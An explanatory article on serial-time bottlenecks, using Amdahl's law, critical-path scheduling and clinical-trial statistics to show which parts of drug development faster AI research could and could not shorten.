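# Serial-time bottlenecks: steps in research and industry that more intelligence cannot shorten

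## What it means for a step to take a fixed time

A serial-time bottleneck is a step in research or industry that takes a certain amount of calendar time, which more people, money or intelligence cannot shorten. Oncologists who want to know how many patients live five years after a treatment have to wait five years, and wheat breeders have to wait for their plants to grow. Such steps matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence because, if AI systems take over much of the thinking in science and engineering, the gain in speed depends on how much of the elapsed time was spent thinking. Most of the vocabulary for these steps is older than those forecasts and comes from people who managed building projects, software teams and early computers.

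### Serial time, throughput and the critical path

Serial time is the calendar time a step needs that extra workers, money or intelligence applied to that step cannot reduce. The stock example is pregnancy. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on why software projects run late, Brooks (1975) pointed out that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women a manager assigns to the job. Nine women can have nine babies in nine months, an average of one a month. This increases throughput, the number of units or projects completed per year, but the first baby still takes nine months.

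Brooks put reaping wheat at the other extreme, because workers can split the field and need not talk. Most work falls in between. Programmers have to learn the project and keep in agreement with each other, and *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four people form six pairs and ten people form 45. Past some point, adding another programmer makes the project later. This delay comes from dividing the work among many people, so it is not serial time, and one very fast worker would avoid much of it.

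Only some of the steps in a project determine when it finishes. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method for finding them, developed with the chemical company DuPont. The planner draws each step as an arrow and links the arrows in the order the work requires. A step can start only when all the steps leading into it have finished, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing times. Calculating these times from the first step to the last gives the project's shortest possible duration. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose total duration equals that minimum, and steps off the chain can run somewhat late without delaying the project.

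Suppose a firm wants to open a testing laboratory. Fitting out the rooms takes four months, the main instrument takes nine months to arrive, and calibration takes two months once both are in place. If the firm starts the fit-out and orders the instrument at the same time, the laboratory can open after eleven months at the earliest. Finishing the rooms in two months instead of four doesn't change that. If the instrument arrives in three months instead of nine, the laboratory can open after six months. That is only five months sooner, although delivery is six months faster, because calibration now has to wait for the rooms.

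Kelley and Walker also assigned each job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which it could be done, and gave various reasons for these limits. There may be room for only five of the ten men available. Two jobs may have to run separately because one would endanger the other's crew. Some jobs cannot begin until materials arrive or someone authorises the funds, and Kelley and Walker drew those waits as separate jobs. A schedule needs only the length of each job, but the reason for that length matters a great deal to whether more intelligence could shorten it.

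### Four causes of waiting

Some steps involve waiting for a physical or biological process that runs at its own speed, such as cement hardening, cells dividing or seedlings growing. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives rough durations for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI might achieve: days or even weeks for cell cultures and some chemical reactions, months or more for animal experiments, and often years for experiments on people.

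Other waits exist because the information does not exist yet. No search today can reveal whether a patient treated this morning will be alive in five years. This wait also involves a process, the progression of the cancer, but speeding it up would harm the patient and would not show how long the patient would have lived otherwise.

Waiting also comes from the order in which steps must happen. A breeder cannot cross plants that have not grown yet, and an engineer often cannot see the second fault in a machine until the first is fixed. This dependence takes no time by itself, but it makes other waits add up, so three one-year steps that would take one year in parallel take three years in sequence.

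The remaining waits come from human rules, queues and staffing. Much of this waiting is not serial time, since more clerks would shorten it. A compulsory thirty-day notice period is harder to classify, because it is fixed for applicants, who cannot shorten it with money or intelligence, but not for a legislature, which could abolish it.

Five ordinary cases sort as follows.

| Wait | Main cause | What else is mixed in | What would change it |
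|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cancer survival | Information that exists only after the events | Time to enrol the patients | Asking about an earlier outcome |
| 28-day concrete strength | Chemical reaction of cement and water | An engineering convention about the day of the test | A faster-hardening mix, or an earlier test |
| Permit queue | Rules and staffing | Surveys the applicant must finish first | More officials, or a simpler rule |
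| Patient recruitment | Staffing and entry rules | How often people fall ill | More hospitals, up to a point |
| Wheat season | Biological growth | Need for this season's seed before the next cross | Different growing conditions |

The third column is there because hardly any real delay has a single cause. Suppose a trial needs to recruit 600 patients and each hospital sees ten suitable ones a year. Twenty hospitals will fill the trial in three years and sixty will fill it in one, so money and organisation can shorten the delay. But if only 300 people a year develop the disease in the whole country, recruitment there will take at least two years however many hospitals join, because the trial has to wait for new cases.

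Clinical trials as a whole show the same mixture. Amodei thinks bureaucracy slows them needlessly, but he attributes much of the slowness to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and investigators need very large studies to tell so small a benefit from chance. If he is right, a much better drug would need a shorter trial even under the same rules. He gives no figures for how much each cause contributes, so this is only an informed opinion.

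A wait is fixed only for a given question and method, so a claim that a step "cannot go faster" is incomplete without both. Concrete gains strength quickly at first and then more slowly, for much longer than a month, and engineers settled on day 28 so that they could compare results. A contractor whose contract specifies the 28-day strength has to wait 28 days, but one who only wants to know whether the formwork can come off may be able to test much sooner. Similarly, measuring five-year survival takes five years by definition, but it may be possible to learn sooner whether a drug helps.

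### Amdahl's law

The fixed part of a task limits how much the whole can be sped up, and computer designers were the first to calculate that limit. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued against the idea that many processors working together would soon outperform a single fast one. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs were for managing data, which he called housekeeping, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. The work seemed to be sequential, so it could not be divided among extra processors. A special-purpose machine might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so he estimated that the maximum speed would be five to seven times that of sequential processing.

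Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries the name:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*)

Here *s* is the serial share of the original time, *p* is the remaining share, and *N* is the number of processors or, more generally, the factor by which the non-serial part gets faster. As *N* grows, *p*/*N* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*.

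Suppose a ten-year research project includes four years of serial time, the same 40 per cent share as Amdahl's. The other six years are design, analysis, writing and other work that a faster mind could shorten.

| Speed of the other six years' work | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Ten times as fast | 4.6 years | 2.2 |
| A hundred times as fast | 4.06 years | 2.5 |
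| Instant | 4 years | 2.5 |

The first doubling of thinking speed saves three years. Going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast saves about seven months. As thinking gets faster, it becomes more useful to apply it to shortening the waits. A method that halves the four-year wait would cut the original project from ten years to eight, a factor of 1.25. After the tenfold acceleration, the same method would cut it from 4.6 years to 2.6, a factor of nearly 1.8.

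The first of the formula's two conditions is that the serial part and the rest do not overlap. If a company builds its factory while the trial patients are still under observation, adding the building time to the observation time would overstate the total. So *s* should include only the serial time on the critical path, which can be much less than the sum of all the waits in a project.

The second condition, which Gustafson disputed, is that the job stays the same size. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. Amdahl's algebra was correct, but Gustafson argued that people who get a bigger computer give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more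 time steps, and that the parallel part grows with the problem while the serial part mostly does not. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how much more work got done in it.

His way of counting gives a larger gain for the ten-year project. If the project still lasts ten years but the compressible work goes ten times as fast, four years pass in waiting as before and the other six hold sixty years' worth of work at the old pace, so the project delivers 6.4 times as much. This gain in throughput may be what matters to an institute that wants to examine more compounds or more crop varieties. But somebody who needs this particular result before starting on the next thing is still limited to a speedup of at most 2.5 times.

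Two recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) counts as serial the share of decisions that an AI system cannot predict and a person has to make, and treats laboratory work, trials and regulatory approval as a separate burden. Liang notes that an AI system might design a perfect drug in seconds, but the clinical trials would still take years. This separation is useful because progress in AI would affect the two burdens differently. Liang concedes that systems able to learn during a task could overturn the result about human decisions, but such systems would not shorten an observation period.

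*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that picks hypotheses to test. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random, and every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. A perfect agent can outperform one with a probability of 10 per cent by at most a factor of ten, and it approaches that limit only when good hypotheses are very rare. If every hypothesis is good, it has no advantage. Luuk made each test in the physical setting a hundred times slower than in the digital one, and even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Compulsory authorisation delays also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital setting, they cut a near-perfect agent's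 lead over the 10-per-cent agent from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

These bounds follow from how Luuk set up the model, in which the agent can choose among tests but can never invent a quicker one. This is a fair representation of serial time as defined above, with the question and method fixed. Real researchers sometimes change the method, which the model does not include.

### Amodei's list of limiting factors

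Economists often ask what one more unit of labour or capital adds when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence and asks what runs short once there is plenty of it. His answer, which he calls a guess, has five parts.

The first factor is the speed of the outside world, which includes the speed of cells, animals, hardware and communication with people, and the need to do many experiments in sequence. The second is the need for data. He observes that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even an enormously more powerful computer can predict only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include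 laws, habits and the legal requirements on clinical trials. The fifth is physical law, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

This list only partly overlaps with the four causes of waiting, because Amodei is listing everything that limits intelligence, and only some of those limits are delays. The speed of the outside world includes both slow processes and dependence on earlier results. Data may be missing because the events that would produce it haven't happened yet, or because nobody has paid for a particle accelerator. Complexity is not itself a delay, but it explains why some delays are so hard to shorten, since the only way to learn an outcome that nobody can calculate in advance is to let it happen.

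Amodei argues that the limits on his list that are hard in the short run may give way later, as intelligence is used to get around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a larger particle accelerator, or help to set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and then to find more and more ways around the other factors, except physical laws. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years relies partly on this expectation.

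In the terms used here, he expects the methods to change, and the waits with them. That seems right, and the history of measurement has many examples. But he does not estimate how long the workarounds would take, and they involve waits too. The accelerator has to be built, and the friendlier jurisdiction needs a government willing to pass the law. Before anyone can trust the cells in the dish, someone has to compare their readings with what happens in living animals or patients, whose responses will take as long as they always have.

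## Why drug trials must follow patients over time

To find out whether a drug helps, investigators give it to some patients, give others a placebo or the usual treatment, and count what happens in both groups over a period called the follow-up. How long the follow-up must last depends on how common the outcome is, how much the drug changes it, and how soon the change appears. Enrolling more patients can make up for a rare outcome or a small effect, but it cannot make a slow effect appear sooner.

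### The three phases

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before it applies for approval. *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the usual size and length of each phase.

| Phase | What investigators must establish | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which doses people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
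| 2 | More about side effects, and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Whether the drug benefits a specific population, and its rarer or later side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Each phase depends on the one before. Investigators cannot plan Phase 2 until they know which doses people tolerate, and they use the Phase 2 results to choose the questions and methods for Phase 3. If "several months" means six, the three phases take 2 to 6.5 years in sequence, excluding any gaps. Phase 2 groups are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial, so the proof has to come from Phase 3, which is usually the longest. If the shares in the last column are right, only 6 or 7 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three. After approval, companies keep checking safety in several thousand more patients.

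### How many events a trial needs

Phase 3 trials of drugs for serious diseases often count events such as deaths, heart attacks or relapses. Many are event-driven, meaning that investigators analyse the results once a chosen number of events has occurred, however long that takes. They plan trials this way because a patient who has had no event adds very little to the comparison. If 10,000 people join a heart-attack trial and nobody in either group has a heart attack, the investigators learn nothing about whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

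The number of events they need depends on the size of the effect, which they express as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among patients who have not yet had one. The hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the control group. With an HR of 0.8, treated patients have events at 80 per cent of the control group's rate, and an HR of 1 means that the drug has no effect. If the two groups are the same size, the required number of events is

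events = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln HR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The term *z*₁ depends on how strictly the investigators want to avoid a false positive. At the usual two-sided significance level of 5 per cent, a useless drug would appear to make a difference, for better or worse, in one trial out of twenty, and *z*₁ is 1.96. The term *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For a power of 90 per cent, *z*₂ is 1.28.

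The formula follows from how precisely a trial can measure the effect. When *D* events divide roughly evenly between the groups, the standard error of the estimated ln HR is about 2/√*D*. The true ln HR must be *z*₁ standard errors from zero for an average result to reach significance, and another *z*₂ standard errors away so that chance rarely makes the result non-significant. Setting the size of ln HR equal to (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × 2/√*D* and solving for *D* gives the formula. This is Schoenfeld's formula, and *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models for Recurrent Event Endpoints* gives a general version for groups of unequal size.

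For an HR of 0.8, the formula gives 845 events. *An approach to trial design and analysis in the era of non-proportional hazards* (Royston and Parmar, 2014) lists the same number for these settings. For an HR of 0.5, the formula gives only 88. Because it divides by the square of the effect, halving a small effect roughly quadruples the number of events.

Dividing the number of events needed by the rate at which they occur gives the amount of observation required. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated patients have a heart attack each year. A drug with an HR of 0.8 lowers that to 1.6 per cent, so the average over both groups is 1.8 per cent, and 845 events require about 47,000 patient-years of observation. With 10,000 patients, that takes 4.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger drug, assuming for simplicity that all patients join on the same day and none drop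 out.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Average event rate per year | Time with 10,000 patients | Time with 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,787 | 1.9% | 20 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 845 | 1.8% | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 88 | 1.5% | 7 months | 3 weeks |

Trials need far fewer patients when the event they measure is common. *Empirical Comparison* includes a plan for a trial modelled on HF-ACTION, a study of people with heart failure, in which the event was death or a stay in hospital. Detecting the assumed HR of about 0.85 with 90 per cent power requires 1,548 events. About 54 per cent of the patients would have an event during the follow-up, so roughly 2,900 patients would be enough, with three years to enrol them and one more year of observation.

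So far, hardly any of this is serial time, because a company that can afford ten times as many patients can finish in a tenth of the time. Few companies could do this in practice. A trial with 100,000 patients would be more than thirty times as large as the biggest in the FDA's usual range, and enrolling them would also take time.

### What extra patients cannot show

For most drugs, a three-week trial would be far too short even if a company could find the 100,000 patients. The formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the trial. Royston and Parmar, two statisticians at the Medical Research Council's trials unit in London, call this a convenient assumption and write that they know of no particular reason to expect it to hold.

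Some drugs take a long time to work. To test their statistical methods, Royston and Parmar simulated a treatment that has no effect in the first year. Its hazard ratio is 0.85 in the second year and 0.70 in the third, and settles at 0.60 from the fifth year on. A one-year trial of such a treatment would have no benefit to detect, whether it enrolled a thousand patients or a million. Every simulated patient had at least four years of follow-up, but the standard test detected the benefit in only 72 per cent of the trials. The same design would have detected the benefit of a treatment with a constant hazard ratio of 0.75 in 87 per cent of trials.

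Other effects fade. In PATCH1, a double-blind trial, 274 people who had had cellulitis of the leg, a bacterial infection that tends to come back, took either low-dose penicillin or a placebo for twelve months. The investigators followed them for up to three years, and 129 had at least one recurrence. When Royston and Parmar reanalysed the results, penicillin seemed to protect people well at first, but the hazard ratio rose quickly and was close to 1 after a year, which means that recurrence rates in the two groups were by then about the same. If the investigators had stopped counting when treatment ended, they might have concluded that a year of penicillin prevents cellulitis, without knowing for how long. The longer follow-up suggests that the protection lasts about as long as the treatment.

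The trial was small, and even its overall result depends on the choice of test. The usual test, which averages the effect over the whole follow-up, just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.052). A test that also allows the effect to change over time gave *P* = 0.023.

A treatment's survival benefit can also outlast its effect on the hazard. GOG111 compared two chemotherapy combinations for advanced ovarian cancer, and in the same reanalysis the newer one had an HR of 0.71 at two years and 0.99 at five. By then it was no longer lowering the death rate, but an estimated 27 per cent of the patients who received it were alive, against 18 per cent of the others. The average gain in survival was 0.2 years when counted over the first two years and 0.6 years over five. A two-year trial would have overestimated how long the newer combination lowers the death rate and underestimated how much it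 extends survival.

Late harms limit a trial in the same way, and regulators have had to decide how long patients should be followed to detect them. In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common standard for drugs taken for more than six months to treat non-life-threatening conditions. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a company should treat about 1,500 people before approval, usually 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. The agency's web page, *ICH E1 Population exposure*, still lists this version as in force.

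The figure of 100 comes with a calculation. If a drug seriously harmed 3 per cent of patients within a year, the chance of seeing no case among 100 people would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. So if no case appears, investigators can be fairly confident that the risk is no higher than 3 per cent. But a drug that harmed 2 per cent of patients would still have a 13 per cent chance of causing no cases in the trial, and if a million people then took it for a year, it would harm 20,000 of them.

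Treating 1,000 people for a year instead of 100 would bring the limit down to about 0.3 per cent. But a six-month trial cannot detect a harm that begins in the ninth month, even if it treats a million people. The guideline relied on evidence that most side effects first appear within the first few months, though it acknowledged that information about their timing was incomplete. It called for longer or larger studies where animal tests or similar drugs gave reason to suspect a late harm. It also allowed the United States and Japan to require the one-year results before approval, while Europe let companies submit them afterwards. Regulators can therefore decide whether patients must wait for a drug until these results are in, but producing the results still takes at least a year.

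In slow diseases and prevention, events are rare and effects may also take years to build up. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo gives osteoporosis as an example in the 2026 essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. A drug for this bone disease has to prevent fractures, which are infrequent and unpredictable. Phase 3 trials of these drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Ageing is the extreme case, because showing that a treatment makes people live longer would mean following large numbers of them for decades. Deaths would occur sooner in a trial of people who are already very old, but such a trial could not test a treatment that has to start in middle age.

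### Better drugs and shorter trials

Amodei claims that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The formula supports this for the time it takes to prove a benefit. Improving the hazard ratio from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the number of events needed from 3,787 to 88, a factor of 43. No company could save nearly as much time by enrolling more patients.

Trials of drugs that work almost perfectly need even fewer events. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* mentions an injection that prevents nearly all HIV infections with a dose every six months. The formula can't be used for a perfect drug, since the logarithm of zero is infinite, but ten infections, all in the control group, would be convincing evidence that the drug works. If the drug did nothing and the two groups were equal in size, each infection would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that the first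 ten would all occur in the control group would be 1 in 1,024.

Investigators can also stop a trial before it reaches the planned number of events if, as Teslo notes, the effect is so large and statistically robust that continuing would be unnecessary or unethical. Weak drugs seldom meet that standard. Investigators check for such an effect at scheduled interim analyses, which use a stricter significance threshold than the final analysis because each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive.

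Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which were approved in nine months and, he thinks, arguably should have been approved in about two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vaccines not only worked very well but were also tested during a pandemic, when many unvaccinated people caught the disease in a short time. An equally good vaccine against a rare infection would have taken longer to prove effective.

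Teslo thinks that better drugs would not speed up trials by themselves. She criticises Amodei for confusing the chance that a drug succeeds with the time it takes to run the trial, and for predicting that trials will take one year. In the transcript of the 2026 interview she refers to, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her criticism of the one-year prediction still has some basis, because Amodei's essay mentions roughly a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well.

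Her distinction is correct, but a drug's chance of success is also different from the size of its effect. Teslo puts the success rate of drugs that enter trials at about 10 per cent. Suppose AI systems raised it to 100 per cent, but the typical drug still had an HR of 0.8. Companies would no longer spend years on drugs that fail, and the same number of candidates would yield ten times as many successful drugs. Throughput would rise, but each trial with 10,000 patients would still take 4.7 years, because knowing in advance that a drug works doesn't make heart attacks happen sooner. Trials get shorter only if the drugs have larger effects, which is what Amodei expects.

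Osteoporosis suggests that trials can remain long even when researchers can predict fairly well which drugs will work. They can test these drugs on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and the results predict the human response unusually well. According to Teslo, 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases. (Her average is about twice the FDA's figure for the same phase, so the comparison between osteoporosis and other diseases is more reliable than either percentage.) Yet the trials are still among the largest and longest, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. The drugs mostly work, but proving it remains expensive because so few people break a bone in any one year.

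The effect-size argument fails for late harms, because the size of a drug's benefit has no bearing on when they appear. A drug that halves deaths within six months could still damage the liver in the fifth year of use. The size of the benefit does affect how much unknown risk is worth accepting. The European Medicines Agency's guideline does not apply to life-threatening diseases, and it calls for more safety data where the benefit is small, where only a few of the people treated will benefit, or where the evidence comes from a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Regulators can therefore approve a very effective drug sooner and look for late harms afterwards. This trade-off is good for someone with a fatal cancer, but much worse for a healthy person who may take a preventive pill for forty years.

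### Raising the event rate

If events are too rare, investigators can enroll patients who are more likely to have them. In the heart-attack example, enrolling people at four times the average risk would raise the event rate from 1.8 to 7.2 per cent a year and cut the trial from 4.7 years to 1.2, if the drug reduced their risk by the same proportion. Such people are harder to find because most patients don't qualify, and there may not be enough of them. Their risk may also still be low. Teslo points out, for example, that fractures are relatively infrequent even in high-risk groups.

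Enrolling people at the highest risk raises an ethical problem because they also have the most to lose in the control group. If a good treatment exists, investigators generally have to offer it to them, which lowers the event rate again and leaves a smaller difference to detect. There is also a scientific problem, because a drug that helps people with advanced disease may not be worth its side effects for those with a mild form, and researchers can find out only by testing it in patients with the mild form.

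For infections, investigators can cause the event themselves by exposing volunteers to the germ, in what is called a challenge trial or controlled human infection study. *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* explains that because exposure is certain, researchers may be able to judge a vaccine or treatment faster, more cheaply and with fewer people. If half of all the volunteers, counting both vaccinated and unvaccinated, fell ill within a few weeks, 176 people would provide 88 cases. At a natural rate of 1.5 per cent a year, 88 cases would take about 5,900 patient-years. Companies can also use such trials to drop a poor candidate early, which *Symptoms and adverse events in controlled human infection models* calls "fast failure".

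Challenge trials have a good safety record. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021. Among more than 15,000 participants, there were 24 serious adverse events, no deaths and no reported cases of permanent damage. This is partly because researchers choose germs whose diseases are treatable or go away by themselves, as *Experiences of participants in ETEC controlled human infection model studies* notes. They also favour young, healthy volunteers, weakened strains and close monitoring. The record is therefore weak evidence of how safe it would be to infect people with something more dangerous.

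Ethicists disagree about how much risk a volunteer may take. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues report that David Resnik proposed capping the chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability, at 1 per cent, while others would set no cap as long as the benefits justify the risk. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some argued that challenge trials were too dangerous at an estimated 0.03 per cent risk of death, which is at the bottom of the range for living organ donors. That estimate came from infections in the general population and did not account for a trial's safeguards. The British government approved the first such trials with the Covid-19 virus in 2021. Challenge trials are harder to justify with germs that can cause chronic illness or that have no highly effective treatment, and Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues give hepatitis B as one example.

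Researchers can't run challenge trials for cancer, heart disease or dementia, because giving a volunteer any of these diseases would be unethical. Even for infections, challenge trials shorten only the wait for exposure. To learn whether a vaccine still protects people after three years, researchers have to vaccinate volunteers and wait three years before infecting them.

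## Drug development time that is not follow-up

On the FDA's usual figures, the three trial phases take between 2 and 6.5 years. But getting a drug from its first trial in people to approval took companies 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). For much of this time, hospitals are negotiating contracts, companies are looking for patients or deciding what to do next, and officials are reading applications, with nobody waiting for a patient's body to respond.

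### Where the years go

Before a drug's first trial, researchers commonly spend four or five years finding a disease mechanism and a molecule that acts on it, then about another year making the drug and testing its safety in animals. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told an audience that animal tests alone can add six months or more (quoted in Comer, 2025, *Makary Talks Faster Drug Reviews, 'Continuous Trials,' DTC Ads*).

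Phase 2 lengthened from 37 to 41 months between 2011 and 2021, and phase 3 from 41 to 44, according to figures from the consultancy McKinsey cited by Fortrea (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. The gaps between trials totalled 17 months per programme in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025).

| Stage | Typical length | Serial time | Time that money or organisation could shorten |
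|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4–5 years | Growing cells, repeated rounds of tests | Choosing targets and molecules |
| Animal tests | About 1 year | Weeks or months of dosing | Making the drug, booking laboratories, writing reports |
| Phase 1 | Up to 2 years | Days or weeks at each dose | Contracts, ethics review, recruitment |
| Phase 2 | 41 months | Weeks or months of treatment | The same, plus data cleaning |
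| Phase 3 | 44 months | Months or years of follow-up | The same, at many more hospitals |
| Gaps between trials | 17 months in all | Very little | Analysis, decisions, fundraising, planning |
| Regulatory review | 10–12 months | Very little | Reading, questions, inspections |

These figures come from different sets of drugs, and one trial often starts before the previous one has finished, so adding them up does not give the length of a single programme.

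Suppose a 44-month phase 3 trial measures each patient's result after a year of treatment. If enrolment takes 16 months, the last patient finishes 28 months after the first one joined. The other 16 months are spent setting up the hospital sites beforehand and cleaning and analysing the data afterwards. Only the last patient's year of treatment is serial time, or 27 per cent of the total.

Sixteen months is a realistic figure for enrolment. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) puts the 2025 median slightly above that, up from 15.9 months the year before. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), cancer trials enrolled faster, but they are slow to fill and made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. The median could therefore rise without hospitals getting worse at recruiting.

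Before a hospital can enrol anyone, it has to agree a contract, get approval from an ethics board and train its staff. A company that adds hospitals to speed up recruitment has to repeat most of these steps at each one, and the last to open may contribute only a few patients. In some trials, staff then check every database entry against the patient's original records, which learninghealthadam singles out as wasteful in *Why Clinical Trials Are Inefficient*. Checking a sample would take less time, and software could do much of the comparison.

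### The claim that 45 per cent is dead time

In April 2026, Makary told reporters that 45 per cent of the time between the start of phase 1 and the application for approval is "dead time". Most news reports took this to mean paperwork. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026), for example, described it as paperwork and other administrative tasks.

Makary's *FDA commissioner: ‘Smarter,’ real-time clinical trials could transform drug development* (2026), an opinion article published that week, defines the figure differently, as the share of the time during which no clinical trial is in progress. It cites no study for the figure. Makary himself encouraged the other reading, since Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data* quotes him as saying that staff spend the dead time on paperwork. But a company between trials may also be analysing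 results, choosing a dose, raising money or manufacturing the drug for the next trial. Very little of that is paperwork, though some of it is slow and some is necessary.

The figure also looks high. IQVIA's 17 months of gaps are about 15 per cent of its 2024 figure of 9.3 years for a whole programme. Leaving out a year of regulatory review, to match Makary's definition more closely, raises the share only to 17 per cent. Even the three-month increase that the IQVIA Institute reports for 2025 would not bring the share close to 45 per cent.

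An older analysis, by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, gives Makary's claim more support. It examined drugs approved between 2008 and 2018 without an expedited review. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in 82 per cent of those programmes, about 17 months passed between phases 2 and 3 alone. If phase 1 to application takes 100 months, 45 per cent is 45 months. A programme would reach that total if it also had a 14-month gap before phase 2 and another after phase 3. A slow programme could have gaps that long, but no published evidence supports 45 per cent as an average for all drugs. IQVIA's figure, which covers recent programmes, seems a better guide.

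### What the US government changed in 2026

Makary's remedy was the real-time clinical trial. Normally, hospitals send data to the company, which cleans and analyses them and later submits a report to the FDA. In a real-time trial, the FDA sees selected results as they occur. The FDA announced two such trials on 28 April. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is an early trial in small cell lung cancer. The FDA had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its hospitals.

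Government Executive's *FDA to pilot real-time clinical drug trials through cloud and AI* (2026) reports that Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, saw a potential saving of "20, 30, 40%" of overall trial time. If gaps take up 15 per cent of a programme, removing them all would save less than the 20 per cent at the bottom of Walsh's range. Reaching it would also require savings inside the trials, perhaps from faster data cleaning. Live reporting cannot make a tumour respond sooner. The FDA also reviews only measures that it has agreed with the company in advance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*.

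So far the two trials have shown that the data link works. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that the FDA planned to choose participants for a larger pilot in August, and that companies and academics had asked it for specific goals and metrics. Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, a later review of the year's initiatives, that any meaningful saving in development time "remains to be demonstrated".

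Other measures target the start of development. The US Department of Health and Human Services estimates that its Operation TrialBlazer programme could halve the time trials take. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) reports both this estimate and a narrower one from the FDA, that changes to phase 1 could save 6 to 12 months. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) advises treating the FDA's figure as a policy objective rather than a demonstrated outcome, and the department's larger estimate warrants even more caution.

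The main tool is a pilot program, and the FDA (2026) published its final design in September. A company works with a research institution to prepare its application to begin human trials, and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives. Meanwhile, hospitals can prepare to open the trial. Teslo proposes going further by copying Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. She reports that Australian hospitals can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones, but her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders.

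At the other end of development, Makary's vouchers for priority drugs shorten the FDA's decision from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two, and six drugs had won approval this way by April. A quick decision can still be a rejection. In an older set of 302 applications for new drugs, the FDA approved only half at the first attempt, and those approved later were delayed by a median of 435 days.

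### Combined phases

Companies can remove the gap between two phases by running them as one trial, called a seamless design. In a typical phase 2/3 trial, patients first receive one of several doses or a placebo. At a point fixed in advance, the investigators drop all but the best dose and continue enrolling patients. By then, the hospitals are already under contract and enrolling, and follow-up of the first patients has begun.

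The saving comes with a statistical problem. Suppose a trial starts with four doses and none works. One will still look best, and if the four results vary independently, the best will on average be about one standard error above the true value. If investigators include those early patients in the final test without adjusting for the selection, they will too often conclude that a useless drug works. They can leave the early patients out, which gives up part of the saving, or include them and require stronger evidence.

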